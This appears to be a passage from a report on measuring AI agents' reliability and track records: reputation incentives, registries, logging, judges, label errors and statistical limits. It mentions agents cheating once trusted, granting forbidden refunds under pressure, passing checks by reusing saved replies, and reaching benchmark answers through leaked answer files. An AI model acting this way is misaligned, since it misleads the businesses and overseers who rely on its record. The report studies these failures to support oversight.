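In their example, the honest fee is 6% of the money handled in each period, a cheat can take 70% of it once, and income next period is worth 90% as much as income now. For each unit of business, the whole stream of fees is worth 0.06 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.6, while cheating brings 0.7, a gain of 0.1. Starting again under a new name costs 0.05, but the agent could still earn about 0.005 under that name, so the net cost is about 0.045. Cheating is therefore more profitable than honesty when 0.1 times the volume of business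 exceeds 0.045, which means a volume above roughly 0.45, where 1 is the volume that a perfect reputation attracts.

In their simulations, volume is the square root of level times maturity. An agent with a level of 0.9 would cross the threshold when its maturity reached about 0.22, so honesty pays only while the record is thin. This result depends heavily on how patient the controller is. If next period's income were worth 95% as much as today's, the fees would be worth 1.2 per unit and cheating would never pay. The calculation also assumes that reputation changes extremely slowly, but a controller who could rebuild a reputation quickly would lose less by abandoning one.

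A deposit that the controller forfeits for cheating can restore the incentive to be honest. With a deposit of 10% of the volume, a controller that cheats keeps only 0.6 per unit. If locking up the deposit costs 3% of its value each period, the value of honest fees falls slightly, to 0.57. Cheating then gains only 0.03 per unit more than honesty, which is too little to cover the cost of starting again, even at the maximum volume.

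In the same model, a larger deposit also makes honest business less profitable, so the agent's controller invests less in quality. Friedman and Resnick make a related objection that entry fees exclude people who have little to gain from taking part. They prefer an identifier that each person can get only once per market and that needn't reveal who the person is. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to the person or company in control, since software is easy to copy.

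The proposals also differ on who should deposit most. Chishti and colleagues would ask more from agents with little reliable evidence, while the threshold in Gatta and colleagues' example makes well-established agents the greater danger. The proposals address different risks, since an unproven agent may be incompetent and a proven one has the chance to steal more. To guard against both risks, a market would need to consider the size of the job as well as the length of the agent's record.

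### Public registries

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for agent registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, meant to give agents portable identities and reputations. It went live in January 2026 with one registry for identities and another for customer feedback; the design also includes a third for independent checks of an agent's work. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied its first few months on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, and found over 170,000 registrations. On each network, only 3% to 15% of registrations had a valid description file and listed a usable service.

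An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and it points to a file that the owner can replace. The identity can therefore keep its ratings even when its owner changes or a completely different model replaces the original.

The ratings are also easy to fake. At least 98.7% of feedback on each network came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. A single top rating, costing between a quarter of a cent and six cents, could lift the median rated agent's score above 90 out of 100. On each network, between 59% and 91% of reviewers used accounts that traced back to a shared source of money. Some of these reviewers may be unrelated customers of one exchange, but the lack of evidence for real transactions is reason enough to distrust the scores. *AgentValve* (2026) adds that the registry sets no limit on how much a buyer might stake on such a score.

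Xiong and colleagues recommend tying feedback to verified transactions, limiting the influence of reviewers who share a funder, and making influence cost more when more money is at stake. These reforms would make ratings harder to fake, but a buyer would still need to know which version of the agent earned them.

### Freezing the refund agent, following the assistant

The airline can freeze its refund agent for a quarter by fixing the model version, instructions, tools and permissions. At 400 requests a day, that yields about 36,000 episodes from one configuration. It can then test the waiting updates separately, install them together, and give less weight to the old record if the model has changed. The agent would go three months without improvements, and an urgent security fix would still force an early retest. The airline should also keep checking for changes during the freeze, since its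 supplier may make some without announcing them.

The general assistant can't stay unchanged in this way. It remembers which suppliers deliver late, saves notes on the owner's preferences and connects to new software as jobs require. In *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) model an agent whose abilities in one period depend partly on what it did in the previous one. If every such change made the assistant a new agent, each of its records would end after one episode.

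A more practical definition of the system holds the model, the scaffold and the rules for adding memories and tools fixed. The current memory and tools are then conditions to note with each episode. The owner can save a copy of the memory every month and give the assistant the same few small jobs with the old copy and the current one. If the assistant compares three suppliers' quotes less carefully with the current memory, something it has since stored may be responsible.

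This works for jobs that the owner can repeat. Nobody can rerun the three weeks spent filling a vacancy with a newer version, because the candidates' replies depended on what the assistant wrote to them. For the assistant's longest jobs, the owner has to rely on a pooled record like Waymo's, but with far fewer episodes, which come from different versions of the assistant.

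## Logging the work and judging each outcome

For every episode in its record, the airline needs a log of what happened and a label for how it turned out. The log should hold enough detail for someone to check the label later, or to replace it if the airline changes what counts as a failure.

| What to log | Example from a refund | Why someone may need it later |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The customer's message and the policy in force | To judge the decision by the rules that applied that day |
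| Permissions | A payment limit of $300 | To tell whether the agent respected the limit or simply could not exceed it |
| Actions | Each lookup, message and payment, with the tool's reply | To find rule violations that the final result hides |
| Resulting state | The booking and the balance, before and after | To confirm that a payment the agent reported took place |
| Interventions | A clerk corrected the amount before approving it | To avoid crediting the agent with the clerk's work |
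| Judge | The reviewer or model version, its instructions, what it saw and its verdict | To relabel episodes if the judge proves unreliable |

People tend to forget the last row. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging the grader's input, rubric and decision, because grading is itself a source of variation. If the grader is an AI model, its provider can also change it without notice.

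Actions that change something deserve the most detail in a log. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) analysed logs from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test. Only 14% to 18% of the agents' steps changed a booking or an order, and the rest gathered information. But Claude Sonnet 4's odds of success on an airline task fell by 96% when it made one change too many or too few, and by 19% when it made one lookup too many or too few.

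The airline has to keep this log itself, since a model provider may be unable to link an agent's separate calls into one session. An insurer who relies on the log will also want evidence that nobody has edited it. In a *tamper-evident log*, each entry includes a code computed from its own contents and the previous entry's code, so if someone changes an old entry, the codes no longer match. The insurer needs its own copy of the latest code, because the airline could otherwise change an entry and recompute all the codes that follow. Even then, the insurer can't tell from the codes whether an entry was true when the airline wrote it. Several Internet-Drafts propose formats for such logs. These are individual proposals, which anyone can submit to the internet's main standards body, and not standards.

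### Five ways to judge an episode

| Method | Cost per episode | Delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the final database state | Almost nothing once someone has written the answer key | Seconds | The key is wrong, or the agent broke a rule on the way to the right result |
| Automated tests | Low once someone has written the tests | Seconds to hours | Work passes but nobody can use it as it stands |
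| A model as judge | Low, but higher for long logs | Seconds to minutes | False alarms, and failures missed in long logs |
| Expert review | Minutes to hours of skilled time | Hours to weeks | Experts disagree |
| Waiting for real consequences | Little to observe, but any harm has already happened | Weeks to years | Nobody reports the harm, or it has several causes |

In a final-state check, a program compares the database after the episode with what it should contain. *Agent-Diff* (2026) tests agents on business software using the difference between the starting and final states. It notes that imitation services give repeatable results but may behave differently from real ones, while live services are realistic but keep changing, so the correct answer has to change with them.

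Waiting for consequences can reveal errors that the other methods miss. Waymo learns of most serious injuries this way, through police reports. For refunds, though, the evidence is biased. A customer who receives $50 too little will probably complain, but one who receives $50 too much may not, so complaints would make the agent look stingier than it is.

### Wrong answer keys in τ-bench

The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks. A model plays the customer, and a program checks the agent's database changes against an answer key. This is among the easiest kinds of agent work to judge, yet Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks. One key required the agent to issue a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allowed this only after the customer changed or cancelled the booking, which this customer did not want to do. Another put the wrong passengers' names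 on new tickets. Several accepted only one sequence of actions where the policy allowed others.

Cuadron and colleagues also found that 31 of the 50 customer instructions lacked necessary detail. After they corrected the keys and clarified the instructions, GPT-5 rose from the lowest score of the three models, 45.3%, to the highest, 78.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 51.3% to 72.1%, and Qwen3 from 49.3% to 58.5%.

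Kirgis and colleagues audited the same tasks before learning of this work. They judged 25 to be faulty. The other team had listed 20 of those and four others, so the two teams disagreed about nine tasks. When Kirgis and colleagues excluded the faulty tasks, the average chance that an agent would succeed five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Errors can also raise scores. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, fixed a scoring flaw that had inflated some models' results. Faults can persist even in widely used tests. *SALUS* (2026) reports a manual review that found errors in 68 of 200 tasks from a popular test of database queries. An official update later changed 21 of those 68 tasks and left the other 47 unchanged.

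The airline could use Kirgis and colleagues' method for finding suspect tasks. They looked first at tasks that almost every agent failed, especially where more capable agents failed more often. They also had two models check the full set. The models found 92% and 96% of the tasks that the human auditors considered faulty, but about a third of one model's flags and a quarter of the other's were for sound tasks. Models can therefore list doubtful labels for a person to decide on.

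A record of the correct final state can also leave out how the agent behaved. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash when customers pushed for a forbidden refund or upgrade, although the two models had similar scores for succeeding repeatedly. The airline should therefore label rule violations separately from success.

### Code that passes its tests

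Automated tests check that a program does particular things, which may be only part of what its users need. In August 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a small study of this difference. It gave an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. Each task had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent could not see the tests those developers had written, and its code passed all of them in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

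METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found that none was good enough to add to its project as submitted. Only four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one contained a functional error that the developers' tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time people had taken to do the original tasks. These figures are rough, since METR's staff reviewed the submissions instead of the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards.

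The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), had four project maintainers review 296 AI-written code changes and 47 human-written ones that their projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68 to allow for this inconsistency. Even after this adjustment, the agents' success rate was on average 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgment than by the tests.

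The tests mostly erred by being too lenient. In a check of 27 problems, METR found only one where the tests rejected a valid solution. The agents had a single attempt, without the feedback a human developer would get, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for current agents.

METR took these problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends against using the test because it is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models' training data may include the problems or their solutions. Contamination is less of a problem for episodes from real work, because most of the tasks are new.

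### Models and experts as judges

A model can read thousands of logs that people don't have time to read. Kirgis and colleagues advise writing a rubric for the model with explicit conditions for each label, refining the rubric on example logs, and then comparing the model's labels with human labels on logs not used for refinement.

That comparison has to include successful episodes. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in the logs of a simulated support desk and showed a judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge could not have detected them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the episodes with these faults, the same proportion as for faultless episodes. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the flag rate on the faultless originals from the flag rate on the faulty copies, which here gives zero.

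Some judges mostly err by raising false alarms. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with long memories, a model judge caught 95% to 100% of the unsafe responses that a human annotator identified, but only 50% to 69% of its flags were right.

Some automatic checks miss nearly every defect. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, though human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge model's notes recorded a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned the customer's cart or the step for confirming an order. But the model's scoring form offered only three categories, and it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The gate also ignored these scores, and rejected a conversation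 only if the agent crashed or failed a fixed check. A track record should have labels for every kind of failure that matters, and bad verdicts should reach it.

Experts set the standard for all these comparisons, but they disagree too. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of graduate students labelling runs of phone-operating agents agreed 88.4% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded. In *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the boundaries set for them, five people labelled 100 logs and were unanimous on 68. The model judge agreed with them on 67 of those. It also flagged nine logs that the majority had not, but eight of those nine had a flag from one or two of the five people. A record that keeps each reviewer's verdict would show that these eight were borderline.

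### Correcting for the judge's errors

Even a good judge can badly distort the failure rate when failures are rare. Suppose the refund agent fails in 1% of episodes, and the airline's judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 3% of successes. In a month of 12,000 refunds, the judge catches 108 of the 120 failures and also flags about 356 of the 11,880 successes. That makes 464 flagged episodes, or 3.87% of the total, and only 23% of them are real failures.

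If the airline knows the judge's error rates, it can work backwards. The flagged rate is the sum of the failures caught and the successes wrongly flagged, and solving for the failure rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true failure rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here the formula gives (0.0387 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.01, the correct 1%. It improves the total but can't show which flags are false.

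The correction is also unreliable when failures are rare. If the airline believes the judge flags 3% of successes but the real figure is 3.5%, the corrected failure rate is 1.6%. If the real figure is 2.5%, the corrected rate is 0.4%. The airline would need people to check about 4,500 successful refunds to estimate the false alarm rate to within half a percentage point. In a month when the judge happens to flag only 2.8% of episodes, the corrected failure rate is negative. If a judge flags failures and successes at the same rate, the formula divides by zero.

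A judge that flags nothing is also no use, because no correction can recover the true defect rate from a flagged rate of zero, as Zhang and colleagues point out about the coffee brand's gate.

The judge's error rates also depend on what it has to read. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three model judges that assessed web-browsing agents. The judges correctly marked as successful 84% to 88% of the successful episodes in the shortest third of the logs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Length may not be the only cause, since long tasks also tend to be harder.

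This can make a worse agent look better. Suppose an agent fails in 7% of episodes and the judge has the error rates above, so the formula gives the right answer. An update then raises the failure rate to 10% and makes the logs much longer, and the judge now catches only half of the failures. It flags 7.7% of episodes, and the airline calculates a failure rate of 5.4% because it is still using the old error rates. Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote won't reliably help, because on logs that the judge usually gets wrong, the majority will be wrong even more often.

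Ameur and colleagues recommend having people review a random sample of episodes, with a known chance of selection for each. Their estimate of the failure rate is the average, over all episodes, of

*m* + (*R* ÷ *φ*) × (*Y* − *m*)

where *m* is a prediction of the chance of failure from the judge's verdict and other features of the log, *φ* is the episode's chance of review, *R* is 1 if a person reviewed it and 0 if not, and *Y* is that person's label, with 1 for a failure. The second term corrects the predictions. Because the reviewed episodes are a random sample, the correction is right on average even if the predictions are poor.

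In the simplest version, *m* is always zero and each reviewed failure counts 1 ÷ *φ* times. The airline might review all 464 flagged refunds and a random 5% of the rest, another 577. It would confirm 108 failures among the flagged refunds. If it found one failure among the others, that failure would count as 20 (1 ÷ 0.05), for a total of 128, or 1.07%. If it found none, the estimate would be 0.9%. Both estimates are close to the true rate, and the airline would review about 1,000 refunds instead of 12,000.

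In a partly simulated test with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that the Rogan–Gladen correction was off by 24.5 percentage points for the worst-affected agent and never ranked all four correctly in 250 runs. With random reviews, the average error for any agent stayed below 0.3 points. The method assumes that the human reviewers are right, a reasonable assumption for most refunds.

### When people disagree about the goal

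The general assistant's owner often has no correct answer to compare the outcome with. Suppose the assistant, told to keep the workshop supplied, switches to a cheaper supplier that delivers two days later. The owner may consider that a success, while the workshop manager considers it a failure. Both views are defensible because the instruction did not specify whether price or speed mattered more.

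The owner can settle some of these disputes by writing down what will count as success before the job starts. For the rest, labelling cost, punctuality and compliance with rules separately, and recording who gave each label, is more useful than giving a single verdict. If the owner later decides that speed matters more, the old episodes will still be usable.

An agent can also ask its user to make a choice the instructions left open. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, describe a research task whose plan called for improving accuracy and recall without giving either priority. The coding agent Codex asked the user which to prioritise when it worked with the team's review tool, but not when it worked without it. The user chose accuracy.

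### Harm that appears late

When the assistant fills a vacancy, the owner can label the episode provisionally at once and set dates for reviewing it, perhaps after the new employee has worked there for three months and for a year. The record should keep every label with its date, so that a reader can tell how much the owner knew at the time. It should also show how many episodes still await a final label. If the owner counted only the settled ones, quick jobs such as ordering paper would dominate the failure rate.

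Late evidence is harder to interpret. If an employee the assistant chose leaves after eight months, the cause may be that choice, the manager or a better offer elsewhere. The log can at least record what the assistant knew at the time, which candidates it rejected and why.

### Logs too long to read

Three weeks of the assistant's work could produce more text than the owner has time to read. Sun and colleagues tested whether models can pick out the decisions that a person ought to check. They built three sets of 100 software cases:

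- **Missing requirements.** They deleted 484 conditions from the task documents, and the model had to find behaviour in the code that the remaining text no longer specified.
- **Silent changes.** They made 500 changes that contradicted the documents but still passed the existing tests. One replaced an exact-match score with a looser measure of similarity.
- **Real sessions.** They cut off logs of people working with coding agents just before the user objected to something, and the model had to identify the decision behind the objection.

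On the real sessions, eight models working from the raw log cited at least one of the relevant entries in 34% to 55% of cases. Longer logs made this harder, and the average for three of the models fell from 67% on the shortest third of the logs to 42% on the longest third.

The team then rearranged the logs with a program that does not use AI. It groups each user request with the agent's actions and response, sorts these groups by task, and links each one to the original text. All eight models did better with the rearranged logs, citing a relevant entry in 37% to 61% of cases. On the longest logs, the three-model average rose by about 11 percentage points, to 53%. However, models that found the right entry did not always understand it, and one model's descriptions of the decision became very slightly worse.

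Sun and colleagues also tried the tool with Codex on five research tasks based on problems that had occurred in earlier automated research. In one, a new method had beaten the old one only after a search with a different budget. In another, a check of an online service had passed by reusing a saved reply instead of contacting the service. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the tool and in none without it. The researchers chose the tasks for their known problems, so the results are weak evidence of how often the tool would help in ordinary work.

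The users' objections are imperfect labels too. People object only to decisions they notice, so a model might correctly flag a serious choice the user overlooked and get no credit for it. Likewise, the small firm's owner would learn little about the assistant's hidden mistakes by counting complaints. A tool like this can give the owner a short list of decisions with links to the evidence. The owner should also read a few randomly chosen parts of the log that the tool did not flag, because it will miss a lot in long logs.

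## How many cases are needed, and why long tasks supply so few

A record with perfect labels can still be too short to support the claim someone wants to make. Suppose the refund agent has handled its first 300 requests without a mistake. An agent that fails on average once in 500 requests would also do this more than half the time.

### The rule of three

To interpret a clean record, statisticians ask how high the true failure rate could be before such a long run of successes would be implausibly lucky. If an agent fails in a proportion *p* of episodes, and the episodes are independent of each other, its chance of completing *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the limit of plausible luck at 5%, which gives

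(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides turns this into *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Under the *rule of three*, if *n* independent episodes contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so the 300 clean refunds rule out failure rates above about 1%. The table shows how long each of the two example agents would need to build a clean record.

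| Success rate to show | Clean episodes needed | Refund agent, 400 requests a day | One assistant on week-long projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | Less than a day | 7 months |
| 99% | 300 | Less than a day | Nearly 6 years |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 8 days | Nearly 60 years |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 75 days | About 575 years |

After a full year of weekly projects without a single failure, the assistant's owner could rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

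Any failure makes the necessary record longer. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the airline would need about 4,700 episodes to show 99.9%. Two failures raise the bound to about 6.3/*n*, so it would need about 6,300. Even a good agent will often need a longer record. If it fails in 0.05% of episodes, half the rate the airline would accept, it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3,000.

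### Failures too rare to test for

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to cover without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Waymo's 271 million miles come close to that distance, but a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

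Aviation engineers have a much stricter target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000. Butler and Finelli, of NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could show that software meets such a target. They also rejected running several independently written programs and combining their outputs by vote. Voting achieves the calculated reliability only if the programs fail independently, and confirming that at such low failure rates would also take an impossible amount of testing.

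Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a clean record says about the future. If an observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and then sees *t* hours without a failure, the chance of a further *s* clean hours is roughly

*t* ÷ (*t* + *s*)

A clean year therefore gives only about an even chance of a second one. For a 99% chance that next week's project succeeds, the owner would need to have seen 99 clean weeks. To be more confident, an observer needs good reasons from outside the record, such as an analysis of a simple design. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such reasons could be strong enough for complex software.

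Few jobs for AI agents need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. But an assistant with access to a firm's bank account could empty it in one transfer, and the owner may want that to happen in fewer than one in 10,000 projects. A single firm can't collect enough cases to show that the rate is this low, so the owner would do better to limit how much the assistant can transfer.

### Parallel copies share faults

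Owners can collect episodes faster by pooling them. If 30 firms each use the same assistant for one project a week, they complete 3,000 projects in 100 weeks. But the rule of three assumes that episodes are independent, and the firms' copies of the assistant share the same model, instructions and supplier, so a faulty update could spoil all 30 projects in a week.

Survey statisticians have a correction for this, which they call the *design effect*:

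design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of episodes in a group, and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes in the same group, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. The effective number of episodes is the total number divided by the design effect. With groups of 30 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.9, so the 3,000 projects provide about as much information as 770 independent ones. If all of them succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.4% instead of 0.1%.

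Adding more copies hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.1, a group of any size provides no more evidence than ten independent episodes. If 3,000 firms each ran one project in the same week and every episode was clean, the results would provide about as much evidence as ten unrelated projects.

The correction is only approximate here, because it is meant for estimating averages, not for records without failures. A record without failures also gives no information about *ρ*, because it can't show whether failures cluster. Some faults also affect every group. If the model mishandles the end of the tax year, all the copies may work well for eleven months and then fail together.

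Programs written independently don't necessarily fail independently either. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases much more often than they would have by chance. Copies of one AI model have far more in common than those programs did.

There is little direct evidence about how strongly agents' failures cluster. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reanalysed two public releases of METR's test runs. In both, the extra correlation among runs launched together, compared with runs launched at different times, was close to zero. But in simulations, the same test detected a true correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence against clustering. It also comes from controlled tests, which lack possible causes of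 clustering such as shared customers or a badly timed policy change.

### Repeating the same tasks

Testers can also get more episodes by giving an agent the same task several times, but this provides much weaker evidence about other tasks than about the one repeated. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Running ten tasks six times each therefore provides far less evidence about an agent's performance on other tasks than running 60 tasks once each.

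Repeating each task can still show differences between agents that have the same success rate. Suppose two agents each complete 60% of their tasks. One always succeeds on the same 60%, so its owner can learn which tasks to give it. The other has a 60% chance on every task, so its owner can't predict which ones it will complete.

Rabanser and colleagues measured this difference by running each task five times with each of their 15 models. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves web browsing, files and reasoning in several steps, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that have no known errors. Where the provider allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' replies. Their measure of *outcome consistency* is the average over all tasks of

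(2*p̂* − 1)²

where *p̂* is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. The preprint used a different formula, which gave zero to every task with a mixed result. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the team corrected it after four readers pointed out the mistake.

An agent can score high on outcome consistency by failing regularly. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds only 16.7% of the time, but its consistency of 0.80 is higher than that of ten others. Five runs per task is also a very small sample. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average, not zero, and five successes out of five rule out only failure rates above 45% on that task. The method can therefore identify an erratic agent, but it can't show that an agent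 is dependable enough to run unsupervised.

Outcome consistency on the tracker ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Agents tended to use similar kinds of action across runs but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Most models handled tool failures well, but rewording an instruction without changing its meaning affected some of them considerably.

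The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to such changes, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. It leaves out safety violations because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of model releases, the score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely rose on GAIA. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

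Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the contrast may arise because bounded work makes consistent behaviour easier. But they warn that the difficulty of the two tests and the way they ran them may also have contributed. With only one test of each kind, and one scaffold for each test, nobody can separate these causes. The team also had to correct the GAIA results before the final version by closing three routes through which agents could reach the correct answers, including copies of the answer file on public websites. Turning off randomness may have made the agents look more reliable than they would be with the settings that work best in practice.

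### Predicting long tasks from short ones

Short tasks are plentiful, so the assistant's owner would save a lot of time if success on one-hour jobs could predict success on week-long ones. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to do this. The *constant-hazard model* assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of the time a person would need. If *T*₅₀ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length *t* is

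0.5^(*t* ÷ *T*₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 80% of two-hour tasks would complete 64% of four-hour tasks. The length at which the agent succeeds with any other probability *p* is

*T*₅₀ × ln *p* ÷ ln 0.5

The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of *T*₅₀, and for 99% success it is about 1/69. An agent that completes half of eight-hour tasks would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of about seven minutes.

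The model wouldn't reduce the amount of failure-free work needed. To show 99.9% success on 40-hour projects, the owner would have to establish that the assistant fails at most once in 40,000 hours. By the rule of three, that takes 120,000 one-hour tasks without a failure, which is the same number of hours as 3,000 projects. But the owner could check short tasks sooner and would discover a bad assistant much earlier.

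Ord based the model on METR's first set of 170 software and reasoning tasks. It fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks of 59 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, compared with the 0.32 that the model predicts. A plausible explanation for the model is that a long task is a series of steps and failing any one of them ruins the whole, so the chances of success at each step multiply. Ord called the evidence only suggestive and pointed out that people did better on long tasks than the model predicts, perhaps because they were better at correcting earlier mistakes.

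In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which a number *k* determines whether the risk of failure falls as a task continues (*k* below 1), stays constant (*k* equal to 1) or rises (*k* above 1). Hamilton's estimate of *k* was below 1 for every AI model, and typically about 0.6. With *k* at 0.6, the task length at 99% success is about 1/1,160 of the length at 50%, compared with 1/69 under a constant hazard. An agent would do better on very long tasks than the constant-hazard model predicts, and worse on short ones.

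Zhao shows that this evidence can't settle the matter, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half the tasks are hard, and the agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of a hard task and a 5% chance in each hour of an easy one. In the first hour, 27.5% of all attempts fail. Most of the remaining attempts are on easy tasks, so the failure rate in the second hour drops to 20.5%. The risk appears to fall, although it is constant within every task.

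Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, two one-hour runs should both succeed as often as one two-hour run succeeds. If the hazard rises during a task, the two short runs should both succeed more often than the long one. Zhao applied this logic to METR's data and found no sign of a falling hazard for any model. For the five most capable models in the older release, the results favoured a hazard that rises over at least part of the task.

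But that finding disappeared in the newer release when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer, but METR chooses long tasks that nobody could split into short ones, such as debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new problem. If such tasks get harder faster than they get longer, the data would look the same as if the agent's risk of failure rose during a task. Zhao concludes that researchers need to test the same task at several lengths.

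### How uncertain the time horizons are

Any prediction from short tasks also depends on measuring *T*₅₀ well. METR calls this length the *50% time horizon* and estimates it by running each model six times on each task and fitting a curve to the results. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the agent can work alone, and agents usually finish much faster than people.

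The table gives three recent estimates. METR (2026) published the first, Lee (2026) reports the second in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the third comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last column applies the constant-hazard model to each.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Length at 99% success if the hazard is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes | 4 minutes (2 to 18) |
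| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 10 minutes (4 to 57) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | At least 14 minutes (7 to 48) |

The intervals are so wide because METR has few tasks long enough that the best models fail them. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above that length were unreliable. Earlier estimates had the same problem with shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and none of those lasting two to four. The constant-hazard model predicts about 36% for the longer tasks, but with so few tasks the gap may be due to chance or to a few unusually hard ones.

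The choice of curve matters even more than these intervals. Setting *k* to 0.6 cuts the 14 minutes for Mythos Preview to 50 seconds. Ord notes that the Weibull curve can put the length at 99% success twenty times lower than METR's curve does, although both fit the data about equally well. He calls these lengths "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

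Even the more modest horizons depend on how long tasks take humans, which is uncertain. METR (2026) estimates that correcting for errors in these times might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten because METR's model doesn't account for how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

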